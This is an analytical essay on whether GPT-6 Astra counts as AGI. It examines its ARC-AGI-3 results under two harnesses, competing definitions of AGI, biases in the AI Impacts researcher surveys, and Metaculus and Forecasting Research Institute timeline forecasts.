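OpenAI's GDPval test, introduced in September 2025, comes closer to its definition. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Tech Trenches could find no GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes a model's testing. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* also found no GDPval figure that would settle the matter. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. Even a high score would not have been enough to show that Astra met the definition, because GDPval tests single assignments, while most jobs involve months of work in which earlier mistakes cause later problems.

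A convincing test would sample work from across the economy in proportion to its value. Astra and people who do each job for a living would receive the same assignments, tools and deadlines, and would work for weeks. Assessors would grade the results without knowing who produced them, and would record each time someone had to step in. Nothing OpenAI released with Astra comes close to this, so the claim that AGI has arrived is unproven by OpenAI's own definition.

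### Intelligence as efficient learning

The result that attracted the most attention at the launch came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The games have little to do with economic work.

The idea behind the games goes back to Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Intelligence, in his view, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his measure is roughly

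intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two people with the same background learn an unfamiliar card game. One plays well after 10 hands and the other needs 1,000. They end up equally skilled, but the first counts as more intelligent because that person needed less practice. AlphaZero had superhuman skill at chess but would do poorly on this measure because it needed millions of practice games to master it.

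ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player gets no instructions. It has to work out the controls, the goal and the rules, and then plan how to reach the goal. The designers keep language and specialist knowledge out of the games so that what a model has read should help it as little as possible.

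The score depends on how many actions a player takes, since each action gives the player more experience with the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Someone who presses every button until something works may finish a level but will score badly.

People can solve all of the games, but the normal human score is well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

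### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize published two main results for Astra on its semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same model, run in different harnesses.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its hidden reasoning after every move. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra keeps its reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, a feature called compaction condenses it, and Astra continues from the shorter version.

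OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol no longer had access to some of its own moves. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

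ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps.

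The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning and the Provider Adapter beat Astra at full effort with the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a widespread comparison, including in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold gain.

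The headline goes too far, though, because Astra needed both its own abilities and a harness that let it use them. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%. That experiment used the public games, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preserving reasoning is not enough to produce a nearly perfect score.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model is tested under the same conditions, but 99.9% is more informative about what Astra can do. OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products, and ARC Prize's human testers were also free to remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

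### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize's researchers had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even on games that machines could finish. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra the best model they have ever tested.

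The foundation still declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. It had said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's result. ARC Prize uses its tests to find what people can still learn more easily than machines. When a model passes one, the researchers look for another such gap. On this approach, AGI arrives when they can no longer find any, which a single perfect score cannot show.

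Deep Blue's critics could explain why its method would be useless outside chess, but this is harder to do for Astra's. In its notes, Astra invented a compact code for recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment that allowed it to write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, then added tools to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. It did this for games it had not seen before, by a method that scientists and engineers also use. The setting is still narrow. Like chess, each game gives the player clear feedback and lets it fail safely.

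### Whether AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI arrived about three years before Brockman said it had. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was weak by later standards but already general-purpose.

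One objection is that language and general intelligence are separate in people. Musser notes that someone with brain damage may lose the ability to use words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. In his view, Astra is a better AGI, but AGI did not arrive with its release. His position is consistent, but he uses "general" to mean only breadth, and most people who ask whether AGI has arrived also want to know how well the machine does the work.

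Goertzel has used Astra and is not convinced. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point doesn't rule out human-level AI, which need not do anything a person can't, but the second is a more serious objection. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. But OpenAI credits its most striking mathematical claim of that month, a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, to a more capable internal model. Astra only formalised and checked the proof. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

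Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the whole internet, or use as much computing power as these systems do to answer a simple question. His objection points to a limit of ARC-AGI-3, which counts the experience Astra gained inside each game but not its earlier training. Chollet's measure would count both. But Bach wants a system that learns much better than people while reading far less, which is a higher standard than matching people.

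Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but whether such failures matter depends on the definition of AGI. A single failure would refute the claim that Astra matches *every* human ability, but Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI only require a system to reach a given standard on most tasks.

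Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and regards success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester complains that several of them describe superintelligence, which is fair, since hardly any human could do eight. Marcus also co-wrote the much less demanding definition based on a well-educated adult.

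Johnson concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. But if there is no agreed standard, it is as hard to show that Astra is not an AGI as to show that it is.

In 2025, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, called OpenAI's o3 a possible "jagged AGI", meaning a system that is superhuman at some things and unreliable at others that look easier. His example was a riddle that resembled a famous one but had a trivial answer. The model gave the answer to the famous version. The phrase fits the evidence on Astra well, but people can agree about that evidence and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Those who give more weight to its strengths will say AGI has arrived, while others will say that a system that fails unpredictably at simple things has not matched people.

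Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the label doesn't matter much. They think no level of AI ability will be a milestone in the way a nuclear test is, where everyone can see whether the bomb went off and the consequences are immediate. Before a system changes the economy, firms have to reorganise their work, build products and learn where the system fails, which takes years even if the technology is ready. Brockman partly agrees. He told Fortune that AGI had come in pieces, not in the single big moment he had once expected.

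Their argument is strongest for systems whose effects depend on wide adoption, and weaker for abilities that a few people can use immediately. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance. An attacker with such a model would not have to wait for firms to reorganise. But this threshold, too, covers only one kind of ability, and OpenAI could apply it without deciding whether Astra was an AGI.

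## Surveys of AI researchers: all tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Its surveys avoid the term AGI and ask when machines could do every task (HLMI) or every occupation (full automation of labour, or FAOL) better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost the same.

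### How the surveys work

Katja Grace, whose 2013 report supplied most of the chess figures, has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2025.

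Each participant saw a random subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same views, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

A second random split decided how participants expressed their forecasts. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had been reached to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would be reached within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL). Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

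To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The 50% date is the year that average reaches 50%. If one researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely by 2050 and another thinks it is 10% likely, their combined 50% date is 2050, although neither thinks it is 50% likely by then.

### Two questions that should agree

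The HLMI question is about "every task" and the FAOL question is about "all occupations", but both require that unaided machines do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both also include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

HLMI seems to imply FAOL. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as giving injections, noticing that a patient is getting worse, and deciding whom to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these and also combine them, since that is itself a task. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but in every survey researchers' forecasts have put it later.

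| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, the figure AI Impacts first published. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

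The gap is smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

Answers to the two questions can also move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Someone who read only the FAOL result would have concluded that researchers had become much more sceptical, even though their HLMI forecast had barely changed.

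The gap appears in the original answers from 2023, so curve-fitting did not create it. Adamczewski (2024) lists these answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report for AI Impacts. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
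| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The answers to the 50% question already differ by 50 years. But the exact FAOL dates depend heavily on the fitted curves. Half of the FAOL group gave no forecast for any year after 2073, and the median chance they gave for that year was 10%, so all their later probabilities come from the fitted curve. A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it cannot properly represent someone who thinks machines may never do every job. A date like 2116 is better read as "not this century, if at all" than as a forecast of a particular decade.

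### Why the dates differ

One possible explanation is that people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest this based on their experience testing the questions, but other answers in the survey count against it. The FAOL group had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Construction and repair were not in the top five. In separate questions about 39 individual tasks, participants expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, but to take 22 years to be able to prove publishable theorems.

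Participants may instead have thought of tasks as short and well specified, such as translating a page, and of occupations as including responsibilities that nobody can fully write down. Their answers about AI research provide some evidence for this. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, but expected the whole occupation of AI researcher to be automatable later than any of the 39 tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year, at any cost, while for an occupation machines also had to do the work more cheaply than people.

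The order of the questions may matter too. Before the FAOL question, participants forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for it. Someone who has just said that machines will not replace judges before 2120 would contradict that answer by forecasting full automation in 2060. Participants did not have to look for the hardest case to answer the HLMI question, so they may have pictured typical tasks. If this explains the difference, they considered their FAOL answers more carefully, even though those answers look extreme.

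A third difference is that only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or a collapse in funding could consistently give a later date for FAOL. But disruption would have to be very likely to explain the gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the original FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve had passed 50%. If HLMI implies FAOL, participants must have seen at least a 60% chance that disruption would keep the machines from arriving by 2051, since 40% of 50% is 20%. It is hard to believe they thought this when their median forecast, without disruption, was only 20 years.

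Finally, some participants may have ignored the instruction about feasibility. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and firms may take decades to adopt machines that already exist. But this would explain the whole gap only if participants expected employers to keep paying people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better for less.

The narrow reading of "task" and the list of jobs seem the most plausible causes, but nobody has tested them. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still do not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to framing. But the review describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier milestone than the survey's. Under that definition,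 a long gap before full automation would be unsurprising.

AI Impacts could separate the explanations by changing one feature of the FAOL question at a time for randomly chosen participants:

- If the list of jobs is responsible, dates should move much earlier for people who do not see it.
- If people expect disruption, adding the HLMI question's assumption should have the same effect.
- If they are thinking of adoption, asking for separate dates for feasibility and adoption should bring the feasibility date close to HLMI.

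To test how respondents understand "task", one version of the HLMI question could state that tasks include physical work and responsibilities that last for months. These experiments would need a large sample because answers vary so widely. In 2023, the middle 70% of estimates of when FAOL would become 50% likely ranged from 20 to 200 years away, so a few dozen people per version would be too few to reveal much.

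Asking the same people both questions would also help. No participant in 2023 answered both, so the gap does not prove that any individual researcher holds contradictory views. If people who saw both questions together revised one of their answers, the answer they kept would show which date they trust more.

### A year or a probability

Participants also give later dates when asked how likely a milestone is by a given year than when asked in which year it will reach a given probability. In 2023, the answers of those asked for probabilities implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057, while the answers of those asked for years implied a 50% chance by 2040. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI.

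The original answers show the effect. The median participant asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median participant asked about the next 20 years gave it a 30% chance, and reached 50% only for the next 40. The same pattern appears for occupations. People asked about the year 2043 typically gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by then. Of those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

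Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question produces better forecasts, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups whose forecasts differed by 17 years. Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because every survey has combined the two forms in the same way. Even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The sample had changed, but participants from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the shift in opinion was probably real.

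### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski noticed that the HLMI dates had received far more publicity than the FAOL dates. To prevent people from choosing whichever they liked, he combined the answers to both questions into a single forecast. It gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
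|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL date of 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116 because he recalculated it.

The pooled 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone, so pooling cannot be the only change. Adamczewski also replaced the average of participants' probabilities with the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2050 at 0%, 2%, 5%, 70% and 95%. The average is 34%, but the median is 5%. If they put the chance by 2120 at 10%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the average is 77% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher because a few extreme answers can raise the average in the early years and lower it in the later ones.

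He could not average the years, because a few participants gave such enormous numbers that the mean answer to the 50% question about FAOL was 784,000 years. He had "very low" confidence that the median was better than averaging probabilities, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. The 80% date depends heavily on whether one uses the median or averages probabilities.

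Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that match all three of a participant's answers exactly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through three points. One participant gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. The change made little difference to the overall result.

Whether pooling is justified depends on why the dates differ. If both groups were thinking of the same event and only the wording shifted their answers, combining those answers is as reasonable as combining the two ways of asking for a date. If one group was thinking of short tasks and the other of whole jobs, the pooled date describes neither. Adamczewski had only "moderate" confidence in the pooling step.

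The middle date is also the least informative part of the result. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a figure in between reflects few participants' views. Adamczewski recommends reporting a range of dates and the extent of disagreement. For example, the middle half of participants gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. This is a better summary than any single year, but readers still need the separate HLMI and FAOL results to know what the researchers were asked.

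### Who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts do not reply. If those who do are unusually interested in advanced AI, their forecast dates might be too early. Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts describes how the team tries to prevent this. The team offered participants $50, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question that year, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit after seeing what it was about. Large surveys of specialists often have similarly low response rates, and a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

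The team also compared people who replied in 2023 with people who did not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other participants. This bias makes the published date slightly too late. If half of those invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of participants instead of 50%, and correcting for the missing 8 percentage points would make the date roughly a year earlier.

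Much of AI Impacts' defence concerns the answers about the risk of human extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised, rather than the dates. Grace shows that people who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk as the whole group, 5%. That is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the risk figure, but it does not show that they had no effect on the dates.

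The 2024 survey has a weaker sample. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, then excluded nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws from. Since the heads of those companies expect faster progress than most experts do, including more of their staff might well make the forecast dates earlier.

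Differences between the researchers who replied and those who didn't cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the survey randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other.

### Researchers as forecasters

Researchers can know how to build AI systems without knowing when others will succeed. Grace and colleagues cite research in which specialists forecast poorly even in their own subjects, and do not claim that their participants forecast any better. Only 7.6% of participants in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. AI Impacts can fairly use this figure to show that the survey did not attract mainly enthusiasts, but it also means that most answers were quick guesses.

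The middle 70% of participants' estimates for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. Yet only 10% of participants said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when people err in different directions, as they might when guessing the weight of an ox. But the wording of a question pushes everyone's answers the same way, and averaging doesn't remove that error. Asking ten times as many people would have made the estimates of 17 and 34 years more precise without bringing them closer together.

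The answers about general ability also fit poorly with those about individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the dates for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Forecasts of distant events should be expected to change more, but changes this large suggest that many participants were responding to a general impression of faster progress instead of adding up what machines could and could not yet do.

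In 2023 they also expected machines to solve famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, three years after machines could do every task. The two forecasts do not quite contradict each other, since people may never solve some of these problems either. If the proof that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 settles one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, machines will have solved it three years after the survey instead of 27.

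A more indirect method supports the earlier of the two main dates. The survey asked participants how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it. If someone had worked in an area for five years and seen it cover a fifth of the distance, the remaining four-fifths would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This calculation has the advantage of relying on what researchers have seen for themselves, but it assumes a steady pace and covers one area at a time. A machine that matched people in every separate area might still be unable to do a whole job.

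Participants' answers about the causes of progress were less convincing. The survey asked them to imagine, for each of five inputs, that the field had had only half as much of it over the previous decade. On average, they thought a slower fall in the price of computation would have slowed progress most, and that less progress in algorithms or less effort from researchers would have slowed it least. That would support forecasters who extrapolate from hardware. But Grace and colleagues suspect some participants misunderstood the question, because so many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress.

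AI Impacts argues that the surveys are still worth running because governments cannot avoid relying on guesses about AI. Whether they regulate it now or wait, they are already assuming something about when it will arrive, and the guesses of people who know the technology are often better than unstated ones. Grace advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates and not to act on the exact numbers.

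## Forecasts made in 2026 for different milestones

AI Impacts' surveys show how much forecast dates can shift when only the wording of a question changes. Forecasts from different groups are harder to compare, because the groups may define the milestone differently and disagree about how fast AI is improving.

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts and scores them, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, give separate dates for the automation of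 programming.

| Milestone | Definition | Median forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 (April) |
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including a school exam and a video game | Metaculus: August 2028 (July) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo: November 2028 (August) |
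| First general AI system | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus: October 2032 (July), February 2033 (September) |
| AGI | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute: 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 (April–May) |

Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2028 and Metaculus' forecast of February 2033 come from readers' comments on the AI Futures Project's August update. The update reported that its authors' forecasts had become slightly earlier since April.

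The forecast dates do not reflect how difficult the milestones are. TED-AI has to match the best experts at nearly everything, yet Kokotajlo expects it only three months after Metaculus forecasters expect a system that can pass a school mathematics exam and play an old video game. The forecasters must disagree about the pace of progress as well as definitions.

Under the full definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AGI is a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas HLMI must be cheaper than people. A footnote instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher bar for each task, but a system could meet it while failing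 at a whole occupation.

The 2050 median is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen, the probability of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. The dates are also for agreement that AGI exists, which could come years after the system itself. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, had objected to an earlier question that asked participants to predict the panel's answers, and the institute revised its report.

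### What would settle the Metaculus questions

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, posted the weaker question in January 2020. Both questions require a single system to pass every test, so a collection of specialised programs does not count. The weaker one can be resolved by a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or, if people disagree, a vote.

| Question | Requirement | Where systems stood in 2026 |
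|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably within reach, but the contest last ran in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a word such as "it" refers to | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, and later models very probably pass |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 reached the score in 2023, but the condition on training data is a problem |
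| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration |
| First general system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | No well-known demonstration |
| First general system | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot | No well-known demonstration |
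| First general system | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Leading models passed the average in 2024, but the minimum for each subject is in doubt |
| First general system | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report it |

Montezuma's Revenge looks like the main obstacle to the weaker question. The player must find keys and avoid traps for long stretches without scoring, which makes the game hard for a program that learns from its score. But success at the game would be poor evidence of generality. A method called Go-Explore finished the level in 2018, with far more than 100 hours of practice. It also set a record on another Atari game, Pitfall, but its developers had to train a separate agent for each game.

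The limit on practice measures something important, since it is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current systems can learn unfamiliar games quickly. But they don't show that a system can do so on this game, and a company gains little by paying for a demonstration.

The SAT requirement could also stop the question from resolving, because developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages that probably contain many more than ten SAT exams. A model that does research mathematics could fail the requirement while a much weaker one met it. The rule made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorised answers, but meeting it now depends more on a system's training data than on its range of abilities.

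The stronger question has a similar problem with MMLU. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that answered correctly could lose marks where the answer key is wrong, so it might be unable to reach 75% in virology.

The Ferrari requirement measures robotics, but Morris and colleagues do not require physical work for AGI. The two-hour Turing test is the best measure of generality among the eight requirements, because judges can ask about anything and look for the odd failures that make current systems "jagged". However, it also partly measures imitation, because a system might reveal that it is a machine by knowing too much or answering too fast.

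A system might meet all four requirements and still not satisfy people that it is AGI. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small prediction market on Manifold, put the chance that the requirements are too weak at 76%. Its author worried that a rigid model could pass without being able to develop truly new abilities for itself.

### Why the weaker date moved later

On 31 August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, to 23 August 2028, although models had improved greatly in that time.

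| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |

A general loss of confidence in AI could explain part of the shift. In the autumn of 2025 both dates moved later, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their own forecasts later during that year. But pessimism about AI should have delayed both dates, and between October 2025 and July 2026 the date for the stronger milestone moved eight months earlier while the date for the weaker one moved another ten months later.

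New forecasters could also have changed the result. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that a group's date can shift solely because its members change. The weaker question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 in July 2026, so newcomers made up roughly 7%. If all forecasters had equal weight, the median would have moved by less than six months even if every newcomer had chosen a very late date. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newcomers' effect could have been larger, but it is unlikely to account for all 16 months.

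The simplest explanation is that much of the probability was on dates that passed without a qualifying system. In August 2025 the forecasters had given a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it was on dates before 26 July 2026. The question was still unresolved on that date, so we can remove the 36%, which leaves 64%. The new median is the date by which the original forecast reaches 68% (the 36% plus half of the remaining 64%), which falls in mid-2029.

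Forecasters who had learned only that the question was still open should therefore have given a median of 2029. The median moved only to 2028, so they had apparently become somewhat more optimistic about the time remaining.

The same calculation for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moves its median from July 2032 to about mid-2034, but the actual median moved by only three months. Good news about AI seems to have offset most of the delay on this stronger question but less of it on the weaker one. This may be because better models are more likely to pass two hours of hard questions, but they do not make a company more likely to test them on Montezuma's Revenge or remove SAT exams from their training data, as the weaker question requires.

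Spreading the probability evenly is a rough assumption, and some of the early dates may have come from people who had not updated their forecasts for years. Even so, a later date for this question need not mean that anyone expects slower progress in AI.

### Changing the definition within one group

To see how much a definition matters, we need the same people to forecast several milestones. The two Metaculus questions come close, because they probably share many forecasters. In July 2026, the milestone with harder requirements was forecast to arrive just over four years after the other, compared with about twelve years in October 2022. The definitions had stayed much the same, so the gap also depends on how fast people expect progress to be, and it shrinks when they expect faster progress.

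The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared more definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the forecasts of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though only some of them answered each AI question. The experts included specialists in nuclear and biological risks as well as AI.

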